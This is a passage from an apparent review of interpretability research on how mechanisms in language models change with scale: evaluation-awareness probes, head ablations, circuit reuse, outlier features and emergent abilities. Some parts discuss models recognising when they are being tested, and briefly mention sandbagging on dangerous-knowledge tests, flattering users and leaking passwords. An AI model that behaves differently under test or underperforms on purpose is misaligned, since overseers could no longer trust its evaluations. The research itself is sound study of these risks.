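The two studies disagree about whether the signal grows with model size, and the wording of the prompts could explain why. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways of telling a model that it was in a test and six ways of telling it that it was in real use, then built a probe direction from each of the 36 pairs. The tasks inside the prompts were identical. Across four Qwen 2.5 models, the correlation between probe score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 across the pairs. The same description of a supervised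 trial gave +0.94 when paired with a prompt about an agent halfway through a job, and −0.82 when paired with one about a private chat.

Each combination gave a similar trend when Noël recomputed it on separate halves of the test prompts, which suggests that the correlations are not just noise, even though each covers only four models. Positive and negative correlations also both appeared in six Qwen3 models and four OLMo 2 models. Noël could apply only one correction to Chaudhary and colleagues' correlation, for picking the best of many layers, and it lowered the correlation only from 0.60 to 0.56. But Chaudhary and colleagues used a single set of prompt pairs, and another set might have produced a different trend.

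### What the probe can detect at the first layer

Manek also found that the best layer in Qwen 2.5 is almost the last one at 1.5B and 3B parameters, but almost the first at 14B and 32B. Manek cautiously suggests that small models rely on surface cues that take many layers to separate, while larger models represent the distinction in early layers and more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt.

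This is hard to believe for the 14B model. Manek counts layers from 1 and takes activations from the residual stream just before each layer's attention. The 14B model has 48 layers, and 1/48 is 0.021, so its best result comes from the input to the first layer. At that point, each token's vector is still its embedding, a starting vector that depends only on which token it is and carries no information about the rest of the prompt.

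The score therefore reduces to

$s_1 = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} v_1 \cdot e(w_t)$

where e(w_t) is the embedding of token w_t. This gives every token in the vocabulary a fixed number and averages those numbers over the prompt. Shuffling the words would not change the result. The direction v₁ is also peculiar. Manek built it from activations at the answer letter, so at this depth it can only point along the line between the embeddings of two letters, such as "A" and "B". The probe at this layer measures how much the prompt's tokens resemble one letter more than the other.

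Such a score can still separate the two halves of the test set because they use different words. The prompts labelled as tests are mostly multiple-choice questions about hypothetical situations, while those labelled as real use are ordinary requests, such as one for a lecture on project planning. Noël trained a classifier using only which words each prompt contained, and it separated the two halves with an AUROC of 0.993. Words like "choices" and "would" pointed to a test, and "write" and "message" to real use. Word identity alone could therefore produce a score well above the 14B model's 0.754.

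This argument holds strictly only for the 14B model. The 32B model has 64 layers, so its depth of 0.031 corresponds to the input to the second layer. By then the first layer has run, and each token's representation can already contain information from earlier tokens.

It is also not quite certain how Manek numbered the layers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used much the same method on 35 models and found that the best layers for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 models were 6 at 1B and 12 at 3B. Manek's depths imply the same layer numbers, but the 2026 paper appears to count from 0. If Manek did too, despite describing the layers as numbered from 1, the best layers would come after one layer of processing at 14B and after two at 32B. The scores could then reflect short phrases as well as single words. Even so, a peak this early is poor evidence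 for an abstract concept when the test set can be separated by vocabulary.

Manek suggests that if large models recognise tests in their earliest layers, making test prompts more complex may do little to hide that they are tests. But if the early signal comes from the vocabulary of the benchmark's prompts, rewriting them could remove it in models of any size.

### Is there a best layer at all?

A best layer means little if several layers score almost equally well. Noël resampled the test prompts and found that the best layer typically moved across 26% of the network's layers, and in one case across 83%. The jump in Qwen 2.5, from 0.96 to 0.02, is larger than both. But if a model scores about equally well near both ends, a small change in the data could move the best layer from one end to the other.

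The Qwen3 results from Nayan and colleagues show how large such switches can be. Each Qwen3 model can run with or without a reasoning mode, using the same parameters. These are the relative depths of the best layers, calculated from their layer numbers:

| Model | Reasoning mode off | Reasoning mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.11 | 0.14 |
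| Qwen3 8B | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The best layer seems to move earlier as the models grow when the reasoning mode is on, but with it off, the best layer is latest in the largest model. At 14B, the best layer is at very different depths in the two modes, though the probe works almost equally well in both (AUROC 0.70 and 0.68). In Gemma 3, the best layer moves later with size in the base models and slightly earlier in the instruction-tuned ones.

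The Gemma 2 results give little support to Manek's account. Nayan and colleagues found that the best layer in the 9B model was layer 4 of about 40, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions, whereas Manek found it near the end. The shift to an earlier layer at 27B is based on a peak AUROC of 0.586, which is so low that the peak's position is not very informative.

The accuracy of better probes may not peak clearly at any one layer either. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests. When Devbunova rewrote the chat requests in a benchmark format, the probe at layer 24 labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Training the probes on both formats for each label cut this to 7.2%. The retrained probes did about equally well at all the reported layers, from 8 to 31, so the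 information was available through most of the network. But they may have learned to recognise the datasets rather than the purpose of a prompt, since the prompts for the two labels still came from different sources.

Directions built from prompt pairs don't always predict behaviour. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), they predicted a behavioural marker about as well as guessing, with median AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56. Nayan and colleagues did find causal effects by steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations as it runs. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layers 4, 9 and 15 together reduced its ability to tell test transcripts from real ones, from an AUROC of 0.676 to 0.552, while random directions had almost no effect. Steering at a single layer did very little, but they tested that in three other models, so the comparison doesn't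 show that the signal is spread over several layers. They also didn't compare the effects of steering at different depths in small and large models, which would be necessary to show that the same work moves to different layers.

### Attention heads that share their keys and values

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) intervened on three Pythia models and three Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and concluded that a model's type of attention predicts the concentration of its circuits better than its size does.

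A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier one, and the contents it mixes are called values. In Pythia every head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values:

$\text{Attn}_i = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}, \quad r = \frac{h}{n_{kv}}$

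Here h is the number of query heads in a layer, n_kv is the number of shared key-value heads, d is the width of a head, and ⌊i/r⌋ is the index of the key-value head that query head i uses. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and two key-value heads per layer, so six query heads share each key-value head. This design saves memory because the model stores fewer keys and values while it generates text. Venkatesh notes that most deployed frontier models use it or something similar.

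The study covered three tasks. In the naming task, a model completes sentences like "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" and should favour "Mary" over "John". The second task was induction on random repeated tokens, and the third was recall of simple facts such as the capital of France. Venkatesh disabled heads by setting their values to zero and counted how many it took to do 80% of the possible damage:

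| Model | Layer of top naming head | Heads to 80%, naming | Heads to 80%, induction | Heads to 80%, shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 8 of 12 | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 12 of 24 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16 of 32 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23 of 24 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 of 28 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 28 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Layer numbers start at 0, and "shared facts" are those that all three models in a family could recall. As a share of the network's depth, the top naming head in Pythia moves earlier with size, from two-thirds of the way through to the middle, and then stays there. Venkatesh describes it as moving deeper.

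In Qwen2.5 the change is much larger. The top naming head is in the last layer at 0.5B and the first layer at 1.5B and 7B. The top head for factual recall moves from layer 4 at 0.5B to layer 0 at 1.5B. Disabling attention at layer 0 reduces factual accuracy by 36.4% at 0.5B, 97.2% at 1.5B and 92.8% at 7B. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition, although three sizes are too few to show whether the change is sudden.

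### What disabling layer 0 shows

Counting heads makes the two families look more different than they are. Zeroing one key-value head in Qwen2.5 disables all six or seven query heads that share it, while zeroing one head in Pythia disables only that head. Counted in query heads, the naming task takes six or seven in Qwen2.5 and two to five in Pythia, so Qwen2.5 needs more heads rather than fewer. For induction, six key-value heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B would amount to 36 query heads, more than the 22 Pythia-1.4B needs. Recall of facts that both the larger and smaller models know is still far more concentrated in Qwen2.5. But when Venkatesh tested Pythia-6.9B on all the facts it knew, rather than only the shared ones, four heads were enough.

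The larger problem is that layer 0 may be necessary for everything. Every later layer works on what layer 0 adds, so damage there could ruin factual recall even if layer 0 does nothing specific to facts. One reason to suspect this is that in both the 1.5B and the 7B model, the top heads for naming and for facts share a key-value head at layer 0, although the tasks have little in common. Venkatesh also found that the critical head in Qwen2.5 stayed the same for easier and harder facts, and interpreted this as a sign of a stable circuit, but a head that the model needs for any text would also stay the same.

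In Venkatesh's controls, zeroing a random head in a middle layer caused no damage, and neither did disabling other layers in the 1.5B model during factual recall. These results show that zeroing values is not harmful everywhere, but they do not show that layer 0 is specific to these tasks. A simple check would be to measure how much the same intervention raises the loss on ordinary text. Replacing the values with their average would also be less disruptive than zeroing them.

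The paper contradicts itself on two details that matter here. Its results table lists one head as enough to break factual recall at 0.5B, but the text gives eight. If the table is right, factual recall is equally concentrated at all three sizes and only the location of the top head changes. The text also attributes the collapse at 1.5B to a single key-value head, but the caption for the same figures describes disabling all the attention in layer 0. If the caption is right, the 97% loss is much less surprising.

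Another weakness of the comparison between families, which Venkatesh acknowledges, is that Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data and tokenizer as well as attention type. The factual prompts also differed, with plain sentences for Pythia and a question-and-answer format for Qwen2.5. Isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require training otherwise identical models with and without it.

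*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) provides independent evidence that early attention matters in Qwen. Blocking early attention layers greatly reduced factual recall in Qwen models, whereas in GPT and LLaMA models the early MLP layers mattered most. But in a different intervention on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, cutting off selected attention layers reduced the study's measure of causal influence by only 8%, while cutting off selected MLP layers reduced it by 84%. So where factual recall seems to happen depends partly on how it is disrupted.

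The 0.5B model keeps most of its factual accuracy without layer-0 attention, while the 1.5B model loses nearly all of it. Factual recall could have moved to layer 0 in the larger model, or the larger model could depend on that layer for some general step that the smaller model can do without.

### An intervention that could show relocation

An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by repeating the France and Italy swap on Qwen2.5-1.5B, replacing only the layer-0 attention output at the country's name. Unlike zeroing, this changes the layer's contribution without removing it. If the answer changed from "Paris" to "Rome", layer 0 would be carrying information about the particular country. If the answer stayed "Paris", even though zeroing the same output made the model lose that answer, layer 0 would be doing something more general. Evidence that the work had moved would also require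 the swap to fail at layer 0 in the 0.5B model and succeed at a later layer of that model, such as layer 4.

For evaluation awareness, an experimenter could use two prompts that contain the same task, introduced in one as a test and in the other as real use. They would swap activations between the prompts only at the task's tokens, one layer at a time. Swapping the inputs to the first layer would do nothing, because those tokens are identical in both prompts. The swap would start to change the model's behaviour only at the layer where information about the introduction had reached the task's tokens. If that layer came at a consistently earlier relative depth in larger models, across many wordings of the introduction, it would be good evidence that the work had moved.

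## Which mechanisms stay the same from small models to large ones?

Many mechanisms that researchers find in small models also appear in larger ones. The best evidence comes from simple language tasks, for which models of different sizes develop similar circuits at about the same point in training.

Circuits in different models can't be matched by the numbers of their attention heads, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. If head 2 of layer 4 copies names in one model, there is no reason to expect the head with that number to do so in another, even one of the same size. Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* gives a practical test: two circuits do the same thing if knocking out each one changes its model's behaviour in a similar way. The other kinds of match he distinguishes, such as timing and position, are only supporting evidence.

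### Finding the circuit that picks "Mary"

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied four tasks in the Pythia models. They measured behaviour in models of up to 12 billion parameters and traced circuits through training in those from 70 million to 2.8 billion. The tasks were:

- **Indirect objects.** After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John", as in Venkatesh's naming task.
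- **Pronouns.** After "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", it should prefer "he" to "she".
- **Later years.** After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", it should choose a number above 32.
- **Verb agreement.** After "The keys on the cabinet", it should prefer "are" to "is".

For indirect objects, they measured the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". They paired each prompt with a corrupted version in which Mary gives the drink, so that "John" becomes the right answer. A connection between two components matters if feeding it the activation from the corrupted prompt weakens the preference for "Mary". Testing every connection separately at many checkpoints would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small changes in each activation.

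They then kept the connections with the largest estimated effects and gave all the others their corrupted activations. The circuit was the smallest set of connections that achieved at least 80% of the full model's performance. For example, if the full model scored "Mary" 4 points above "John", the circuit had to score it at least 3.2 points above, even though most of the network's connections carried activations from a prompt whose answer is "John". A circuit that passes such a test is called faithful.

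The circuit solves the indirect-object task in three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. These include induction heads and, in most of the models, duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to its earlier occurrence.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this information to the end of the prompt and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output. Copy suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

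### What recurred, and when

The same types of head appeared in models of different sizes after about the same amount of training. In most models, induction heads and successor heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens. Successor heads promote the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", and help with the years task. Name-mover heads formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens. The models learned each task as these heads formed or shortly afterwards.

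Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks faster. On the indirect-object task, the models from 410M to 2.8B parameters learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned at about the same rate as the 160M model.

A companion study cited in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found similar timing in three models of about 1 billion parameters, where induction and previous-token heads formed within the first 0.3–2% of training tokens. Two billion tokens, about 0.7% of Pythia's training, falls within that range. The previous-token heads that Trott followed grew slightly earlier and faster in larger models, but their growth curves had an average correlation of .95 between models of different sizes, compared with .99 between runs of the same size. The correlation between different sizes was higher when both models were larger.

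Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn skills in order of how often the training text requires them, much as Gurnee and colleagues suggested for features. The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, so they would learn common skills at about the same time. This would explain the continuity across sizes, but only for skills common enough for small models to learn.

The particular heads changed, even within one model. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Other heads took over this role, and performance stayed stable. A monitor built around that head would have stopped working, even though the algorithm had not changed.

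### How closely the algorithms match

Tigges and colleagues worked out the indirect-object algorithm in Pythia-160M, then used three scores to check whether it persisted in larger models and through training. There was one score for each step:

$\text{score} = \frac{\text{effect of disabling the recognised heads}}{\text{effect of disabling all heads that could act at that step}}$

For the last step, for example, the recognised heads are the name movers and copy suppression heads. They scored above 70%, and the recognised heads for the other two steps generally scored above 50%. All three scores stayed fairly stable through training in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Heads of the expected types therefore account for most of the effect in the last step, but other components could account for nearly half the effect in the earlier steps. A larger model could use an additional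 mechanism in those earlier steps and still score well.

The scores also don't reflect a difference that Tigges and colleagues report in the text. The circuit in Pythia-160M, the smallest model, does not use duplicate-token heads, while the circuits in the larger models do. The score for the first step counts induction and duplicate-token heads together, so a model could switch entirely from one type to the other without changing its score. The difference is small, since both types detect repeated names, but it appears even on a task this simple.

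The comparison covers only a 17-fold range of sizes within one model family, which is narrower than the paper's headline suggests. Pythia-70M never learned the indirect-object task, and tracing circuits in the 6.9B and 12B models would have taken too much compute. In the original study of this task, on GPT-2, copy suppression heads hurt performance by lowering the score of the correct name, whereas in Pythia they help by lowering the score of the wrong one. Because heads that do the same thing can have opposite effects in different circuits, there is reason to apply Trott's test to the whole circuit as well as its parts.

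The level of detail at which circuits are described also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that, in models of up to 4 billion parameters, circuits built from whole attention heads and MLP layers were more consistent across examples of a task, but circuits built from individual neurons were more specific to that task. Tigges and colleagues used whole heads and MLP layers, so some of the continuity they found may disappear at a finer level.

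### More components, but a smaller share of the model

Larger Pythia models generally used more components to do the same task. The correlation between model size and the number of heads and MLP layers in the circuit was .9 for later years, .72 for both indirect objects and verb agreement, and .6 for pronouns. Because there were just six models, only the correlation for later years is significant at the 5% level. Tigges and colleagues interpret the trend as more heads sharing the same roles.

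A circuit can have more connections in a larger model while making up a smaller share of that model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits for another task kept 29–32% of the connections in Pythia-70M but only 2.5–3.2% in Pythia-1.4B. This seems to be the opposite of the earlier finding, but the circuits in the 1.4B model still have about six times as many connections. That model has about 408 heads and MLP layers, compared with 54 in the 70M model, and the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of that number.

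The circuits in the larger models also matched the full model's output less closely. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's rose from 0.23–0.27 in the 70M model to 0.51–0.65 in the 1.4B model. The 1.4B circuits still kept 83–94% of the model's accuracy, so a circuit can give the right answer while omitting more of what the model does.

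### Comparing numbers in six newer models

The Pythia results come from a single family of older models. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, looked for shared circuits in six newer models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Every model answered questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" with at least 98% accuracy.

They reversed the two numbers to get a second prompt with the opposite answer, then copied the output of one head at a time from the "Yes" prompt into the "No" prompt. The effect in this table is the share of the gap between the two answers that copying a head's output closed, where 1 would mean a complete switch to "Yes":

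| Model | Layer of top head | Relative depth | Effect of top head | Effect of next head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17 of 28 | 0.61 | .32 | .28 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 24 of 36 | 0.67 | .37 | .20 |
| Qwen3 4B | 22 of 36 | 0.61 | .33 | .17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18 of 28 | 0.64 | .22 | .13 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 15 of 32 | 0.47 | .23 | .09 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 25 of 42 | 0.60 | .08 | .07 |

In all four Qwen models, one or two heads about 60–67% of the way through the network seemed to write the answer into the residual stream. When Bhardia and colleagues plotted the residual stream along its two main directions of variation, "Yes" and "No" prompts overlapped just before the layer containing these heads and separated just after it. Adding the main direction of a head's output to the activations, or subtracting it, could change the answer. This is good evidence that the mechanism stays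 the same across two generations of Qwen models and a fourfold range of sizes.

In the larger models, the steps before the one that writes the answer matched less clearly than that step did. In the 1.7B and 3B models, a single earlier head fed both of the top heads, with effects of .10 to .25. The strongest connection that Bhardia and colleagues list is only .06 in the 7B model and .02 in the 4B model, although they describe the structure as consistent across all the Qwen models.

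Bhardia and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 and Gemma 2 work differently from Qwen, because the signal appears earlier and is spread over many heads. The table supports this for Gemma, where no head stands out. But Llama's top head has over two and a half times the effect of the next one, a larger gap than in any of the Qwen models. The main evidence that Llama works differently is that "Yes" and "No" prompts are already separate before its top head's layer. As with the plots of true and false statements, Qwen could have the same early signal, hidden by larger differences between the prompts. A probe trained on the labels would be a better test.

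Llama and Gemma were also the two largest models and the only instruction-tuned ones, so the difference could come from family, size or fine-tuning. Other comparisons across families give mixed results. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) found that the circuits GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models use for modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock, had 52–82% structural similarity. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* found different circuits in different architectures at about 1 billion parameters, and warns that if this is also true of frontier models, each would need its own analysis.

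### A task that only the 70B model could do

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, took the methods developed on small models to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They studied how it answers multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. Such a question requires the model to know the answer and to give the letter in front of it. The smaller Chinchilla models could not do the second part:

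| Model size | Accuracy when choosing a letter | Accuracy when choosing the answer's text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would give 25%. The smaller models also failed on questions that needed no knowledge, where one option repeated a given word. They answered with a letter, but not reliably the right one. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that this is because multiple-choice questions are rare in training text, not because the task needs a very large model. Feng and Steinhardt's finding that the instruction-tuned Tulu-13B could do a similar task gives some support to this.

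The methods carried over well, and Lieberum and colleagues wrote in an informal summary that "nothing fundamentally broke at scale". Thirty-two of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 13 of its 80 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the positive direct effects on the correct letter. When the researchers replaced these components' outputs with those from a prompt with a different correct answer, the model's choice mostly changed to match. One group, the "correct-letter heads", attended from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copied it. Other heads gathered information from the text of that answer and passed it to the correct-letter heads.

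They understood the components less well. Three dimensions captured the relevant part of a correct-letter head's queries and keys. These dimensions seemed to encode an item's position in a list, such as "second option". But they also encoded something specific to the usual letters, because they recovered only a third to half of the loss when random letters replaced A, B, C and D. With numbers as labels, the model did the task poorly and the heads seemed to contribute little.

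Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct effects on the answer had much smaller total effects, though later layers may have compensated. They also did not study how the model determines which answer is right.

The Chinchilla study therefore shows that methods used on small models can also work on a 70B model. It can't show that mechanisms stay the same, because the smaller Chinchilla models had no working mechanism for the task to compare with the 70B model's.

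### What the choice of tasks can and cannot hide

Tigges and colleagues chose their tasks partly because small models could do them. The tasks therefore exclude any ability that appears only in large models, and they provide little evidence of how many such abilities or underlying mechanisms exist. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that harder tasks, which allow more possible solutions, might show different trends. The number comparisons have a similar limitation, because they included only models that answered almost perfectly.

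The continuity is still informative even though the small models were selected for being able to do the tasks, because larger models could do the same tasks in a different way. A larger model could have replaced the name movers with something else, much as function vector heads seem to take over from induction heads in few-shot learning. For indirect object identification, Tigges and colleagues found no such replacement up to 2.8 billion parameters, which is evidence against the view that larger models routinely discard the mechanisms of smaller ones.

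This continuity may not extend to frontier models. Few-shot learning shows that a mechanism can become less important even when it remains in the model, and the evidence for the name-moving circuit comes only from models far below frontier size. There are also few good ways to copy a name, so a larger model has less room to find a better method than it does on tasks that a small model solves with a crude shortcut.

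### Shared parts in safety-relevant behaviour

Safety-relevant behaviours may be built largely from mechanisms that small and large models share. A model that flatters its user has to find the opinion the user expressed earlier and repeat it, which could involve some of the same attention heads that copy names. A model that reveals a password from its instructions has to copy the password to its output. If frontier models still use the circuits found in small ones for these steps, researchers would know what kinds of component to look for, though they would have to locate the particular heads in each model.

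This is an argument rather than a finding, since none of these circuit studies tested a safety-relevant behaviour. It is most plausible for routine steps, such as detecting repetition, retrieving a word and copying it, and less plausible for the decision to take those steps. The heads that copy a password could work the same way whether or not the model should reveal it, so understanding them would not explain why the model did.

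The same problem arises with Chinchilla's correct-letter heads, which convert an answer the model has already chosen into a letter. A model that deliberately failed a test of dangerous knowledge could use the same heads to give a wrong letter. The important difference would be in the earlier steps that chose the answer, which Lieberum and colleagues left for future work. Finding the same heads in a smaller model would not show whether the two models choose their answers in the same way.

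## Is size itself the cause?

An internal change that appears at a certain size may still have another cause. The best-documented example concerns outlier features, a few dimensions of the residual stream where activations are many times larger than elsewhere. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found that these features spread abruptly to every layer at about 6.7 billion parameters. But in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters that did not develop them.

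### How outlier features spread

Dettmers and colleagues found the outliers while trying to fit large models into less memory. Their method stores numbers in 8 bits instead of the usual 16. In its simplest form, it scales every activation by the largest one and rounds the result to a whole number between −127 and 127:

$x_8 = \text{round}\left(\frac{127\,x}{\max |x|}\right)$

Most activations lie between −3.5 and 3.5. If the largest is 3.5, the rounding method has 255 levels for that range. If one outlier reaches 60, only 15 of those levels cover the original range, and the other activations lose most of their detail. With this kind of rounding, a 13B model predicted text worse than a 6.7B model did.

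A position counted as an outlier feature if its activation reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% of tokens. Models were compared by perplexity, a measure of prediction error. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Setting at most seven outlier features to zero raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, while zeroing seven random positions raised it by 0.1%.

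These are the ten models they examined, in order of perplexity. GPT-2 comes from OpenAI, the Fairseq models from Meta and GPT-J from EleutherAI:

| Model | Perplexity | Outlier features | Layers affected | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% |
| GPT-2 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% |
| Fairseq 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% |
| GPT-2 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% |
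| Fairseq 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% |
| Fairseq 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% |
| GPT-J 6B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% |
| Fairseq 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% |
| Fairseq 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% |

Dettmers and colleagues describe a sudden shift between 6B and 6.7B parameters, from 65% of layers to 100% (their data table gives 62% for the smaller model). But the two models come from different developers and differ in training data and design. Within the Fairseq family, the share of layers still rises sharply, from 52% at 2.7B to 100% at 6.7B, but the increase could happen anywhere in that range.

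LLM.int8() plots the same data against perplexity, where the change looks gradual, and concludes that perplexity matters more than size. The number of outlier features partly supports this. It never falls as perplexity improves, but it is lower in the 1.5B GPT-2 model than in the smaller 1.3B Fairseq model. However, only one pair of models shows this difference, and the share of layers with outliers still jumps when perplexity falls from 13.8 to 13.3, so the fitted curve is more gradual than the data points.

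### The same size without the outliers

Ahmadian and colleagues kept size fixed and varied the training. They trained 6B models from scratch with the same architecture, changed a few settings, and measured how much average performance on eight tasks fell after 8-bit rounding. Four settings made a difference:

- Weight decay keeps parameters small. Rounding cost 0.09% of performance with strong decay and 1.36% with weak decay.
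- Gradient clipping limits how far one training step can move the parameters. Adding it to the model with weak decay eliminated the loss from rounding.
- The number format used in training was either fp16 or bf16, which covers a wider range of magnitudes less precisely. With moderate weight decay, the fp16 model lost 1.73% and the bf16 model lost nothing.
- Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. More dropout made rounding more harmful, but even extreme dropout cost less than 1%.

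These differences are small, and some could be due to chance because each setting was run only once. The result for the largest model is more convincing. Ahmadian and colleagues trained a 52B model with the settings that had worked best. Its average score was 77.3 before they rounded the model's numbers and 77.4 after. OPT-66B, a Meta model of similar size, lost about 42% in the earlier work.

Ahmadian and colleagues also looked for the outliers directly and found none in the 6B variants or the fully trained models by Dettmers and colleagues' definition. When they lowered the threshold from 6 to 4.2, the fp16 model with moderate weight decay had six outliers, which affected about two-thirds of its layers and tokens, while the other 6B variants still had none. Training choices alone can therefore produce outliers in models of the same size. But when Ahmadian and colleagues defined outliers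 relative to the spread of each token's activations, the number of outliers did not clearly predict the damage from rounding.

A large model need not have outlier features, but size could still contribute to them. Ahmadian and colleagues saw very little damage from rounding in 410M-parameter models, so they moved to 6B. Larger models may be more sensitive to a training choice that barely affects small ones.

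In any comparison between Pythia models, some of what looks like an effect of size could come from the training settings, because the models' learning rates differed.

### Sudden jumps in a score

The way researchers measure a change can also make it look sudden. This is the main issue in the dispute over emergent abilities, which larger models have, smaller models lack, and researchers cannot predict from the smaller models' results. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of these apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric.

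Suppose that the loss on each token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N. The probability of getting one token right is then

$p(N) = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)$

where c is positive and α is negative. If an answer has k tokens and scores a point only when all of them are right, its expected accuracy is about $p(N)^k$. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.95 raises accuracy from 3% to 33% and then 77%. The expected number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 1 and then 0.25. A plot of accuracy could make the smallest model look incapable of a task that it was already getting half right.

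Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped with size, but when they counted token errors in the same answers, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on accuracy. They also examined abilities that others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. More than 92% of these appeared under two scores, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

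Schaeffer and colleagues' claim was about models' outputs, but measures of internal structure can have the same problem. For example, a small improvement could turn a truth probe's failure into a success under Bao and colleagues' cut-off. Similarly, an activation can become an outlier feature by growing from 5.9 to 6.1. The threshold does not explain the whole jump in outlier features, though, because the median magnitude of the most common outlier in the Fairseq models also rose, from 16 at 2.7B to 40 at 6.7B.

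A model's mechanism can also change while its score changes smoothly, as happened when new name-mover heads took over in Pythia-160M. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a claimed emergence persists under a different metric, prompt and subset of the data, and whether there is evidence of an underlying mechanism.

### Does the jump survive a better measure?

Some jumps in performance still appear when it is measured with a continuous score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested snapshots of models on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval. Besides accuracy, it measured the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which averages the squared errors in the model's probabilities. All three began to improve only once the loss on the pretraining text fell below a certain level.

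*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports that several continuous measures of small models' output change abruptly at about the same point. If this is right, sudden reorganisation doesn't require a large model.

Other evidence points towards gradual change. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a re-analysis of two sets of publicly ranked models, containing 1,186 and 4,569 models. None of the 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition. But pooling models from many developers can smooth out real jumps. If each family learned a task abruptly at a different size, the combined curve would still rise gradually.

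Several abilities could also share one cause. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues' conclusion that supposedly emergent abilities result from in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge. If so, a stronger mechanism for learning from examples could improve scores on many tasks at once. Function vector heads are a plausible candidate for that mechanism, but Lu and colleagues' conclusion is about behaviour and does not identify the mechanism behind it.

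### Comparing models at the same loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* proposes calling an ability emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This definition does not include model size. A larger model usually reaches a lower loss on the same data, but a smaller one can match that loss by training on more data.

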